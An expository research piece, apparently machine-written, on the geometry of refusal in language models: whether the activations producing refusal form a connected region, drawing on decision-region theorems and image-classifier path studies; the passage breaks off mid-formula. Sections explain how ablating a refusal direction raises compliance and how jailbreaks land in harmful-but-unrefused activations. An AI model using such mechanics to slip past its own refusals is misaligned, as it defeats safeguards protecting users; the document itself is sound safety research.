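# Are refusal and harmful-content regions in a language model's activation space connected?

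## Activations, refusal regions and what connected means

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts the next token. To do this, it represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which it revises many times. These vectors are called activations. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and after this training some activations lead the model to refuse and others lead it to answer. We can picture the activations that lead to refusal as a region in a space with several thousand dimensions, and ask whether that region is one solid piece, several separate pieces, or a piece with holes where the model answers harmful requests.

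The design behind nearly all current language models is the transformer, a stack of layers. Write xᵢ for the vector at token position i when a layer begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the usual simplified account of what the layer does:

u = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = u + MLP(u)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one token at a time. Each step adds its output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

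Refusal comes from fine-tuning, further training that teaches the model to follow harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A chat model receives each request inside a template, with marker tokens before the instruction and after it, where the model's turn begins. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the markers after the instruction because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

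### The refusal region

To define the region, fix a layer, a token position and a context, meaning the rest of the prompt and whatever the model has computed from it. Run the model up to that layer, overwrite the activation at that position with some vector h, and let the remaining layers finish. Call the resulting probability of refusal p(h). The refusal region is then

R = { h : p(h) > 1/2 }

Every step after the substitution is continuous, so each point of R has a small ball around it that also lies in R. This makes R an open set, which simplifies the definition of "connected" below.

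Arditi and colleagues estimate p with little computation by adding up the probabilities of the few tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals. For the small chat model Gemma 2B, one token is enough, the "I" of "I cannot". They then take the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. From their validation and test data, they drop harmful instructions that score below zero and harmless ones that score above it.

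This is a slightly crude proxy. Arditi and colleagues print one reply that opens with a refusal but then supplies the harmful content, and another that contains neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and R changes depending on whether indirect refusals count as refusals. R also depends on the cut-off for p. If p has two peaks of 0.9 with a saddle of 0.6 between them, a cut-off of 0.5 gives one region and a cut-off of 0.7 gives two. Some substituted vectors may produce gibberish, which places them outside both R and the compliance region, the set of activations that make the model answer.

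R also changes with all three of the things held fixed, including the layer. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compares three forms of prompt across 108 matched sets. The forms are already separable at layer 1, but the structure associated with refusal emerges only in later layers. Geometry also gives a reason to expect R to differ between layers. Let F be what one layer does to the vector at the last token of the prompt, with the context unchanged. Then h lies in R at that layer exactly when F(h) lies in R at the next. If F folds the space, one connected piece of R at the later layer can correspond to two at the earlier layer. For example, in one dimension with F(h) = h², if R at the later layer is h > 1, then R at the earlier layer is h > 1 together with h < −1.

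At the end of the network, we can work out the region by hand. If we ignore a rescaling step, each token's score is a linear function of the final vector. With a single refusal token, p exceeds one half when the sum of e^(other score − refusal score) over all other tokens is below 1. That sum is a convex function of the vector, so R contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. With two refusal tokens, R can split into separate pieces. Suppose the vector is a single number h, two refusal tokens score h and −h, and three other tokens score 0. Then p exceeds one half when e^h + e^(−h) > 3, which happens when h is above about 0.96 or below about −0.96. This toy model has two refusal regions because it has two ways to begin a refusal.

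The model computes different things at different tokens, so it matters where activations are measured. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template. According to the researchers' summary of the same title on the forum LessWrong, activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, and activations at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses. At the template's last token, a harmful instruction that the model accepts falls among harmless instructions that it accepts. When the researchers deleted the template tokens after the instruction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

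The same h can lead to a different reply in a different prompt, because later layers still read the other tokens through attention. Arditi and colleagues give some idea of how much context can matter. They edited models so that these could no longer write one refusal-related direction into the residual stream, then sent harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of them under its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. The edited Qwen 7B changed little, complying with 79.2% and 74.8% respectively. Changing the system prompt changes h as well as the context, so these figures mix two effects. They are still a reason not to describe "the" refusal region of a model based on one template.

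### The harmful-content region

The harmful-content region, H, is the set of activations that represent a request as harmful, however the model then responds. H and R are different sets. Zhao and colleagues find a direction for harmfulness that differs from the direction for refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of a harmless instruction leads the model to treat the instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the instruction is harmful.

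They separate the two with a "reply inversion task". After giving the model an instruction, they ask whether the instruction could cause harm and tell the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the instruction is harmless, a push along the harmfulness direction flips the answer to "Certainly", while a push along the refusal direction mostly leaves it at "No". A LessWrong reader objected that answering "No" is hardly a refusal, and the authors agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by bringing out refusal words. The objection also applies to R, as long as R is defined by a reply's opening words. *HARC* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method meant to couple harmfulness and refusal, also reports that the two are separable directions. R also extends beyond H, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests that merely sound bad.

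R is defined for every vector, because one can always substitute the vector for the model's activation and see whether the model refuses. The natural way to define H starts with the prompt. A person judges whether the prompt is harmful, and the activation it produces gets the same label. This method can't label an activation that no prompt produces, because there is no prompt to judge.

H can be extended to all vectors, but the choice of method affects whether H turns out to be connected. Zhao and colleagues infer a model's "belief" about an instruction from the cluster its activation falls into. If this is extended by assigning every vector to the nearer of two cluster centres, H becomes everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the rule itself makes H convex and therefore connected. A more flexible classifier could fit the same prompts equally well but split H into separate pieces.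 The alternative is to substitute the vector into the model and ask the model about harm. H then depends on the wording of the question and on whether the model can interpret a vector unlike those it normally computes.

### Connected, convex and simply connected

R is a decision region, the set of points to which a classifier gives the same label. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, use the standard definition, in which a set is connected if no two disjoint open sets together cover it while each contains part of it. An open set such as R is connected exactly when a path inside the set joins any two of its points. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so every convex set is connected.

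A set is simply connected if it is connected and every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, frame the loop condition as whether the loop can be filled by a surface that stays inside the region.

Two more terms describe what lies outside R. A gap is the part of H that R does not cover. A pocket is a piece of the compliance region that R encloses on all sides. (Pockets do not always exist. Beise and colleagues prove that in networks no wider than their input every piece of a decision region runs off to infinity, and an enclosed piece cannot.)

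Four figures in the plane show how these properties come apart. Everything outside R counts as compliance here.

| Figure | R | Connected? | Convex? | Simply connected? | Pocket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | x > 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Disc | x² + y² < 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ring | 1 < x² + y² < 4 | yes | no | no | yes, x² + y² ≤ 1 |
| Two separate discs | (x − 2)² + y² < 1 or (x + 2)² + y² < 1 | no | no | no | no |

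The ring is not convex because the segment from (−1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0) runs through the middle, which is outside R. The two discs are not connected because any path from one to the other has to cross the line x = 0, where R has no points. The ring has a pocket even though it is connected, while the complement of the two discs is connected.

In two dimensions, a region has a pocket exactly when it contains a loop that can't be shrunk to a point within the region. This doesn't hold in higher dimensions. The shell 1 < x² + y² + z² < 4 has a pocket in the middle, but any loop in the shell can slide around the pocket and shrink to a point, so the shell is simply connected. A solid doughnut has an unshrinkable loop but no pocket. Showing that every loop in R can be shrunk would therefore not rule out pockets in a 4,096-dimensional activation space.

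A flat slice through a region can't show that the region is disconnected, because a path joining the separate pieces may run outside the slice. For example, cutting a doughnut from top to bottom through its centre shows two separate discs, although the doughnut is one piece. A slice that isn't convex does show that the region isn't convex, since every slice of a convex set is convex.

### What a jailbreak needs

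The model answers a harmful prompt if the prompt's activation lies in H and outside R, whatever the shape of R.

Whether the refusal region R is connected does not determine whether it covers the harmful-content region H. Suppose R is the half-plane x > 0 and H is the disc (x − ½)² + y² < 1. R is convex, and therefore connected, but it does not contain the point (−¼, 0), which is in H. Now suppose R is the two separate discs and H is two smaller discs of radius ½ with the same centres. R is disconnected but covers all of H. A pocket is useful to an attacker only if it overlaps H.

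Connectedness is linked to jailbreaks in one way, which also depends on the shape of H. If H is connected and touches two different pieces of R, there must be a gap, meaning a part of H that lies outside R. Otherwise the pieces of R would divide H into disjoint open parts, and H would not be connected. For example, if R is the two discs and H is the strip between x = −2 and x = 2 with y between −¼ and ¼, then H reaches into both discs and contains the origin, where the model complies. Evidence that R is fragmented would therefore matter much more if it came with evidence that H is connected.

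Some activations do seem to lie in the harmful-content region H but outside the refusal region R. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks, but not all, weaken the refusal signal while leaving the model's internal judgement of harm in place. A prompt can also disguise a harmful request so well that the activation falls outside H too, and then R would not protect against it even if R and H matched exactly.

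Tiny changes to an image often change the label a classifier gives it, but Swaminathan and Akgün point out that being close to a boundary does not mean the region is fragmented. Likewise, a refused prompt can be very close to the boundary with compliance even if the refusal region is connected.

### Which activations count

So far h could be any vector, but users can only type prompts. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they are countable, meaning they can be listed one by one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), whose proofs require a countable set of inputs, notes that language models satisfy this assumption. The activations that prompts produce, called reachable activations, are therefore countable too.

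A countable set of activations with at least two points is never connected. If a and b are two reachable activations, the distances from a to all the reachable activations form a countable list. There are uncountably many numbers between zero and the distance from a to b, so some radius in between is missing from the list. The sphere of that radius around a contains no reachable activation and separates a from b. The same argument works for refused prompts, answered prompts, or prompts about gardening, so we learn nothing about refusal from the fact that the reachable refusal region is disconnected.

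*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations, so the set of activations is no smaller than the set of prompts. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Some choice of parameters gives the two prompts different activations, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and randomly initialized parameters avoid the zero-volume set with probability one. Gradient descent does not then move them into it. The researchers also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in pairs, around 5 billion comparisons, and found no two that coincided.

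In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) call everything between the reachable points "holes". They prove that steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, almost surely lands in a hole. Practically any vector would, because the reachable points are countable and so have no volume. The distance between the steered activations and those points therefore matters more. On three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, steered activations stayed well away from what any vocabulary token would have produced at that position, though the nearest token was usually the original one. Mishra and colleagues leave the general question of closeness to future work.

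The question is worth asking only if we fill in the space between the points, which we can do in three obvious ways.

The simplest choice is to allow every vector, as the definition of R does, but this includes large regions that no prompt comes near. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that most modern transformers can produce every possible output vector if the input vectors can be chosen freely. Each layer in these models normalises its input, which bounds what the layer adds, and a large enough incoming vector can make up for any bounded addition. Safety training cannot change that, so the whole space always contains vectors that lead to harmful text. Jiang and Haghtalab also say that the theorem does not apply directly to prompt attacks, where inputs are tokens.

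Experimenters can leave the reachable set without meaning to. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the set of natural activations might have, swapping single coordinates between those activations will eventually produce unnatural vectors. It also finds such vectors with three popular intervention methods. A pocket that appears only outside the reachable set may meet the definition but be irrelevant to people who interact with the model only through prompts.

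A second way is to put a ball of radius r around each reachable activation and ask whether the balls form one connected piece. The answer depends on r. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of activations from Nikolaou and colleagues' prompts was 0.129 apart in the middle layer and 0.620 apart in the last. With r = 0.1, some balls overlap in the middle layer but none do in the last, so there are as many pieces as prompts in that layer. With a large enough r, all the balls merge into one piece. A claim about connectedness in this sense should therefore come with a range of radii and a check that the model refuses throughout the balls, not just at their centres.

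The third way is to fit a smooth surface to the activations and stay on it. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a version by Luo and colleagues, who train a generative model on activations and use it to move steered activations back to where natural ones lie. This approach is probably closest to what people mean by the geometry of refusal, but it makes the result depend on the fit.

These versions can have different answers for the same R. Suppose R is the half-plane y > ½ and natural activations lie along the curve y = sin x. R is convex, and therefore connected, in the whole plane. On the curve it is infinitely many separate arcs, one at the top of each wave, and moving along the curve from one arc to the next means passing through the region where the model complies. If R is instead two separate discs and the curve crosses only one of them, once, then R is disconnected in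 the plane but a single arc on the curve. The plane is the right space to consider for someone who can edit activations, but someone who can only send prompts has to stay close to the curve.

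## What theorems say about connected decision regions

If we fix the layer, token position and context, the rest of the model is a classifier whose input is a single vector h, and the refusal region R is one of its decision regions. Several theorems give conditions under which a classifier's decision regions must be connected. Transformers don't meet most of these conditions, so the theorems don't tell us whether R is connected, but their proofs show how a region can split.

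### The width theorem

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, study plain feed-forward networks. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ, the activation function, to every coordinate. They prove that every decision region is open and connected under three conditions:

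- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, so none is wider than the input.
- σ is continuous and strictly increasing, and its values cover all the real numbers.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, meaning that it discards no more dimensions than the layer's width forces it to.

Leaky ReLU, max(t, αt) with 0 < α < 1, meets the condition on σ, but ordinary ReLU, max(t, 0), does not because it maps every negative number to zero. The rank condition is mild, since matrices without full rank have zero volume among all matrices and training is unlikely to produce one.

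The proof works backwards from the output. The network predicts a class when that class's score is higher than every other class's score. Each of these comparisons holds on one side of a flat boundary in the last hidden layer's activation space, so the set V of activations that produce the prediction is an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected. The proof then finds all the inputs that the last hidden layer maps into V, in two steps.

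1. Undo σ. It has a continuous inverse, and continuous maps send connected sets to connected sets. This step can bend V, so V may stop being convex.
2. Undo the map y = Wx + b. Since W has full rank and the layer is no wider than its input, every y comes from at least one x. We can choose one such x for each y so that it varies continuously with y. The other solutions differ from it by vectors that W sends to zero, and these form a flat subspace through the origin. Adding the same subspace at every point of a connected set leaves it connected.

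The result is again open and connected, so the same two steps work for the layer before, and so on back to the input.

The second step fails if the layer is wider than its input. The map then reaches only a flat slice of the wider space, and V can meet that slice in several pieces. The smallest example, derived here, has one input and two ReLU units:

ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) = |h|

If the network refuses when |h| > 1, the refusal region R has two pieces, h < −1 and h > 1. In terms of the two units' outputs, a and b, the network refuses when a + b > 1, which defines a connected half-plane. But as h varies, (a, b) moves only along the two positive half-axes, which form an L. The half-plane contains the outer part of each arm but not the corner that joins them, so the refusing outputs that the units can produce are still in two pieces.

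Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU turns the sum into (1 − α)|h|, so a threshold of 1 − α gives the same two pieces. The network then meets every condition except the one on width. For an input with d dimensions, d + 1 units are enough, one each for h₁ and −h₁ and one for each remaining coordinate. R can then be everything outside the slab −1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same threshold in training. On a two-dimensional task in which one class had separate parts, a network with two hidden units learned a connected region, and three units were enough for a disconnected one. They also show why each layer must be no wider than the one before it, and not just no wider than the input. Their example takes two inputs, narrows to one unit and widens again to two, and its region is x₁ + x₂ > 2 or x₁ + x₂ < −4. (The paper prints "and" for "or", which would make the region empty.)

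### Weaker conditions

With a single hidden layer, σ no longer has to cover all the real numbers, so Nguyen and colleagues can include functions such as the sigmoid. The values of σ then fill an open box, and the part of V inside that box is still convex. In deeper networks, the pulled-back set may no longer be convex, and restricting a nonconvex set to a box can split it into pieces. They give an example of a ReLU network with a disconnected decision region, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each.

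Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, allow σ to be flat in places, as long as it never decreases and takes every real value. They also prove that if a network has a single output score and no layer wider than the input, the score over any bounded set reaches its maximum and minimum on the set's boundary. This maximum principle gives another proof that such networks have no pockets, since the score would have to be lower inside a pocket than anywhere on its edge.

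| Result | Width | Activation function | Full rank? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, any depth | no layer wider than the one before | strictly increasing, covers all reals | yes | connected |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one hidden layer | no wider than the input | strictly increasing | yes | connected |
| Beise and Dias Da Cruz, decision regions | no layer wider than the one before | never decreasing, covers all reals | yes | connected |
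| Beise and colleagues | no layer wider than the input | strictly monotonic, or ReLU | no | every piece unbounded |
| Beise and Dias Da Cruz, maximum principle | no layer wider than the input | never decreasing | no | no pockets |

All five results also assume that the activation function is continuous.

Beise and colleagues tested the width limit by training ReLU networks to separate a sphere from a larger sphere around it, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They ran each of 24 settings 100 times, and only networks wider than their input reached perfect test accuracy. The limit mattered much less on standard sets of small images of digits, letters and clothing, where networks far narrower than the number of pixels could classify every training image correctly.

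They also show that a narrow network's decision region can be disconnected inside a bounded box, even with leaky ReLU. With leaky ReLU, the region may still be connected in the whole space, but any path between the pieces must leave the box. A model's natural activations are also bounded in size, so a guarantee about the whole space could be of little use for them.

A connected decision region can still contain adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units to distinguish a nearly upright digit 1 from copies tilted 15 to 20 degrees to either side. The theorem implies that the "tilted" region is connected, even though its natural examples form two separate groups. They built a path from a left-tilted 1 to a right-tilted 1 that passed through an adversarial example, a slightly altered upright 1, and the network labelled every image they sampled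 along the path as tilted. The theorem applies to every class, so if it held for a chat model, the compliance and refusal regions would both be connected.

### Where transformers break the conditions

Here the input is h, which is as wide as the residual stream. The MLP in each layer usually has an inner layer several times wider, which violates the width condition. The activation function is often unsuitable too. For example, GPT-3 uses GeLU, which falls to about −0.17 before it rises, so it isn't increasing and its range doesn't cover all the real numbers.

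Attention doesn't have the form the proof needs, a matrix followed by a coordinate-wise σ. With the other tokens fixed, its output is a continuous function of h, but it computes its weights with softmax, which makes them all depend on one another. Beise and Dias Da Cruz mention a related memory network that their results don't cover because it uses softmax.

Residual addition, where a layer adds its output to its input, makes even very narrow layers flexible. Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, prove that residual networks with one ReLU unit per block can approximate any integrable function if they are deep enough. They also tested networks on separating a disc from a ring around it. Plain networks of width two failed at every depth tested, while residual networks with two or more hidden layers enclosed the disc.

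The theorem measures error by total volume, so it doesn't quite prove that regions can be disconnected. An approximation of two separate blobs could join them with a thread of negligible volume. An exact example is easy to derive, though:

h − 2·ReLU(h) = −|h|

One unit and the residual addition therefore fold the line in half, so the region below −1 after the addition comes from two separate pieces before it, h < −1 and h > 1.

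How much folding is possible depends on the size of the updates. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, study residual networks whose stream is no wider than the input, though the inner layers can be wider. If the updates are very small or very large compared with the vector carried forward, the network can't enclose one class within another, and a "tunnel" remains from the inner class to the outside. Networks between these extremes can close the tunnel. When they trained a residual network of width two on nested circles, the tunnel typically didn't appear with standard starting weights, but it did when the weights started closer to zero. These networks had no attention, so the result is only a rough guide to transformers.

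They had no normalisation either. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) warns that layer normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how one models it.

The conditions in the width theorem are sufficient for connected regions but not necessary, so a transformer that breaks them can have disconnected regions but doesn't have to. Modern image classifiers also break them, but Swaminathan and Akgün report evidence that these classifiers' regions are simply connected. Whether a language model's regions are connected depends on its trained weights.

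### The shape just before the output layer

The output layer gives token t the score wₜ·z + bₜ, where z is the final vector after normalisation, wₜ is the token's output vector and bₜ is a constant. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) prove that these scores divide the space into convex cells, one for each token, in which that token scores highest. They also note that current models usually set bₜ to zero.

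With those constants at zero and RMS normalisation, the cells become cones. This derivation is made here. RMS normalisation divides h by rms(h), the root mean square of its coordinates, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Let G be the diagonal matrix of those constants. Token t wins if, for every other token s,

(wₜ − wₛ)·Gh / rms(h) > 0

Since rms(h) is positive, we can drop it without changing the sign, which leaves (wₜ − wₛ)·Gh > 0. If h and h′ both satisfy all these inequalities, so do h + h′ and every positive multiple of h. The vectors for which token t scores highest therefore form a convex cone. This cone is different from the cones of refusal directions that researchers study in earlier layers. Older layer normalisation often adds a learned constant vector after rescaling, and the set is then still a cone but may not be convex.

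Now suppose that the model always writes its highest-scoring token and that it refuses when this token is one of several refusal openers. R is then a union of cones, one per opener, and such a union can be disconnected. Take four tokens with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), let G be the identity, and let the first and third tokens open refusals. The first wins when h₁ > |h₂| and the third when h₁ < −|h₂|. Together,

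R = { h : |h₁| > |h₂| }

R consists of two opposite wedges that meet only at the origin, which isn't in R. Any path between them must cross the line h₁ = 0, where neither refusal token is the most likely. The region is the same if we define refusal, as before, by a combined probability above one half.

If we count a tie between two refusal openers as a refusal, their cones join whenever they share a wall. Given the model's weights, a linear program can check this by searching for a vector at which the two openers tie and both score higher than every other token. An equivalent test is to multiply all the output vectors by G and check whether the segment between the two openers' vectors is an edge of the convex hull. Each corner of a polygon has only two neighbours, so opposite corners of a square can be cut off from each other. In four or more dimensions, one can place any number of points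 so that an edge joins every pair. The example in the plane therefore probably makes a split look more likely than it is in a model with thousands of dimensions.

### Going back through earlier layers

The preimage of R under an earlier layer can have more connected pieces than R but not fewer, at least if the model normalises the input to each update, as most do.

The reason is Jiang and Haghtalab's result that each step can produce every possible output vector. A step maps h to h + f(N(h)), where N(h) is the normalised vector and f is the update. They prove the result by showing that, for any target y, some h satisfies h = y − f(N(h)). As a function of h, the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. The argument still works when the other tokens are held fixed, since f can be any continuous function.

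Suppose R consists of two disjoint open pieces just before the output layer. The vectors at the previous layer that map into one piece and those that map into the other form two disjoint, non-empty open sets, so R is disconnected there too. The same argument applies at every earlier layer. A split at the output would therefore show that R is disconnected in the whole activation space of each layer, but not whether it is disconnected among the activations that prompts produce. If R were connected at the output, it could still be either connected or disconnected at earlier layers.

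An example in the plane, also derived here, shows how a new piece can appear. Suppose the refusal region at the later layer is the half-plane h₁ > 1. The layer adds (3, 0) to vectors that point directly left, adds less as the direction turns away from left, and adds nothing to vectors that point straight up, straight down or to the right. The vector (−1, 0) moves to (2, 0), inside the region, but (−10, 0) moves only to (−7, 0), outside it. Vectors on the line h₁ = 0 don't move, so they stay outside. At the earlier layer the region therefore has two pieces, the original half-plane and a bounded island to the left of the line. If the model instead complies when h₁ > 1 and refuses elsewhere, the island is a pocket of compliance.

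This kind of folding maps different vectors to the same point, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that MLP blocks need not be one-to-one. This is compatible with different prompts almost surely having different activations, because there are only countably many such activations and a layer can fold the space without mapping any two of them to the same point.

The step also can't fold the space where h is long enough. Suppose that a change of one unit in N(h) changes the update by at most K units. A small change in h changes N(h) by at most 1/rms(h) times as much, so it changes the update by at most K/rms(h) times as much. Where rms(h) is greater than K, the update changes less than h does and can't cancel out the change in h, so folds can only occur where rms(h) is at most K. Measuring K and the typical size of a model's activations would show whether this bound rules out folding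 for those activations.

### How large a barrier has to be

If the refusal region R is disconnected, a barrier of non-refusing activations must separate its pieces. In a d-dimensional activation space, that barrier must have at least d − 1 dimensions, just as dividing a three-dimensional room takes a wall rather than a wire.

To see why, let a and b be two points in a d-dimensional ball, both outside a smooth set B with at most d − 2 dimensions. Choose a third point c in the ball at random, and go in straight lines from a to c and then to b. The first leg can hit B only if c lies on a ray from a through some point of B. Together these rays have at most one dimension more than B, so at most d − 1, which means they have zero volume in the ball. The same is true of the rays from b for the second leg, so almost every choice of c gives a path that avoids B. A chain of overlapping balls extends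 the argument to a connected region of any other shape.

In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, a barrier that splits R needs at least 4,095 dimensions. If a jailbreak method moves activations smoothly along 20 directions from a fixed starting point, the set of points it can reach has at most 20 dimensions and can't split R. The set of all possible jailbreak prompts is countable, so their activations can't split R on their own either. A long list of successful jailbreaks is therefore not evidence that R is disconnected.

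The argument applies to sets with no thickness, but the compliance region is open, so each jailbreak activation in it is surrounded by a small ball of activations that also produce compliance. Removing these balls usually still leaves R connected. However, if R has a narrow neck, one small ball may be enough to block it, and many overlapping balls can form a wall that divides R.

A barrier between refusal regions needs fewer dimensions if it only has to separate natural activations. If those activations lie on an m-dimensional surface, a barrier within that surface needs only m − 1 dimensions. For example, on a curve such as y = sin x, a single compliant point separates the refusals on either side of it.

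A set of jailbreaks with enough dimensions to divide R can still leave it connected if the set has a gap. The slab in the example, −1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1, has no gap, because the model fails to refuse throughout it, whatever the other d − 1 coordinates are. To show that jailbreaks divide R, an experimenter would have to rule out a path around them in all of those d − 1 directions.

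## Paths and surfaces built inside the decision regions of image classifiers

The most direct way to show that two points lie in the same piece of a decision region is to build a path between them that stays inside the region. Researchers developed this test on image classifiers, where the space is the set of all possible images, with one dimension for each colour value of each pixel. The usual networks don't meet the conditions of the width theorem, so a path is not guaranteed to exist.

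### Finding a path

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced a path-finding algorithm in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) and gave fuller results in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018). The algorithm starts from two images, x₁ and x₂, with the same predicted label.

1. Take the midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2. If the classifier gives it a different label, add the smallest change that restores the right one.
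2. Draw straight segments from x₁ to the midpoint and from the midpoint to x₂, and check the label at closely spaced points along both.
3. If every point has the right label, stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each half.

The spacing between checked points was about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original images.

The main tests used CaffeNet, an early network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each test paired an ordinary photograph with one of three kinds of image: another photograph with the same predicted label, a photograph of something else altered slightly to get that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The researchers tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and reported a path between the two images in every case. Three other networks gave similar results. The 2017 paper concludes that a path always exists, but the 2018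 version says only that the evidence "hints" at this and that the sampling is not a formal certificate.

The paths had about 10 corners on average and were only 1.0001 times as long as the straight line. The detours are larger than this ratio suggests, because the extra length grows with the square of the sideways movement. A path with a single corner halfway along would have to move sideways by about 0.7% of its length to become that much longer. Without such detours, many paths would leave the region. About 80% of random mixtures of two images from a region stayed in it, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't, so the regions are not convex.

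Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, built paths without the repairs. They trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 200 numbers that summarise each image instead of its pixels. They then drew a straight line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 89% of the lines stayed in the "ship" class. Such lines connected each ship directly to at least 220 others, and chains of them connected all the ships. The corners of these paths are therefore real ships, though the points between them are blends.

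They infer that the region is star-shaped, meaning that the straight line from some central point to any other point stays inside the region. Their figures don't establish this, since chains of lines show only that the ships are connected. The task was also fairly easy, with two classes and a much smaller input space than usual.

### Paths along which the classifier stays confident

Fawzi and colleagues required only that the label stay the same. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths along which the classifier also stays confident. They measured confidence with the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the class. Their limit of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of about 99.9%.

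Their method starts with two low-loss images, A and C, and finds the point B with the highest loss on the line between them. An optimiser then lowers the loss at B, moving it only at right angles to the line. The optimiser also penalises large changes to the image and differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting image, B′, looks almost identical to B, and the new path runs from A to B′ to C. If the loss still peaks too high on either half, they can repeat the procedure there. The researchers found a low-loss path between every pair of images they tried, mostly using the network GoogLeNet. The 2025 conference version by Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues adds examples from other networks, including a vision transformer.

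They also measured the peak loss, or barrier, on 5,000 straight lines between real images and 5,000 between a real image and an adversarial example with the same predicted label. The mean barrier was 2.27 for real pairs and 5.82 for pairs with an adversarial example. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 0.3%. With 1,000 classes, a class with a probability of 10% can still be the most likely one, so the label doesn't necessarily change at a barrier of 2.27.

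Much of the barrier between real images was loss already present at one endpoint. After subtracting the loss of the worse endpoint, the mean barrier was 1.00 for real pairs and 5.19 for the others. All these figures describe straight lines before any bypass, so they are evidence about convexity, not connectedness. The researchers also found paths to adversarial examples, though these took more rounds of repair.

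Connected regions can also extend far into images that people would label differently. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, gradually changed a photograph of one class, such as a goose, towards a photograph of another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step, they moved the image towards the terrier, leaving out the part of the movement that would change the classifier's confidence in "goose", then added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but the classifier still confidently labelled it a goose.

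For a normally trained ResNet-50, confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along straight lines from the original photographs to such endpoints, but only 0.56 across triangles formed by a photograph and two endpoints. The region therefore seems to have many narrow arms that reach towards other classes. If a chat model's compliance region had similar arms, it could be connected and still extend far into harmful content.

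### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that high input dimension is enough to make most regions connected, even before training. They conjecture that, in a randomly initialised network with d input dimensions, two random inputs with similar outputs almost always have a path between them along which the output barely changes. The probability that no such path exists should shrink exponentially as d grows.

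Their proof sketch has three steps.

1. Small changes to the input cause small changes to the output, so we can divide the input space into cubes tiny enough that the output hardly varies within each.
2. Label each cube by the narrow interval that contains its output. A chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label then gives a path.
3. Pretend that each cube gets its label at random, independently of the others, and has the right label with probability p.

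This turns the problem into one from percolation theory, which studies when randomly open cells in a grid join up into an endless cluster. In two dimensions, cells must be open with a probability of about 0.59. The threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, so in thousands of dimensions even a rare label can form such a cluster. Let P be the probability that a cube with the right label belongs to the endless cluster. The sketch estimates it from

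1 − P = (1 − pP)^d

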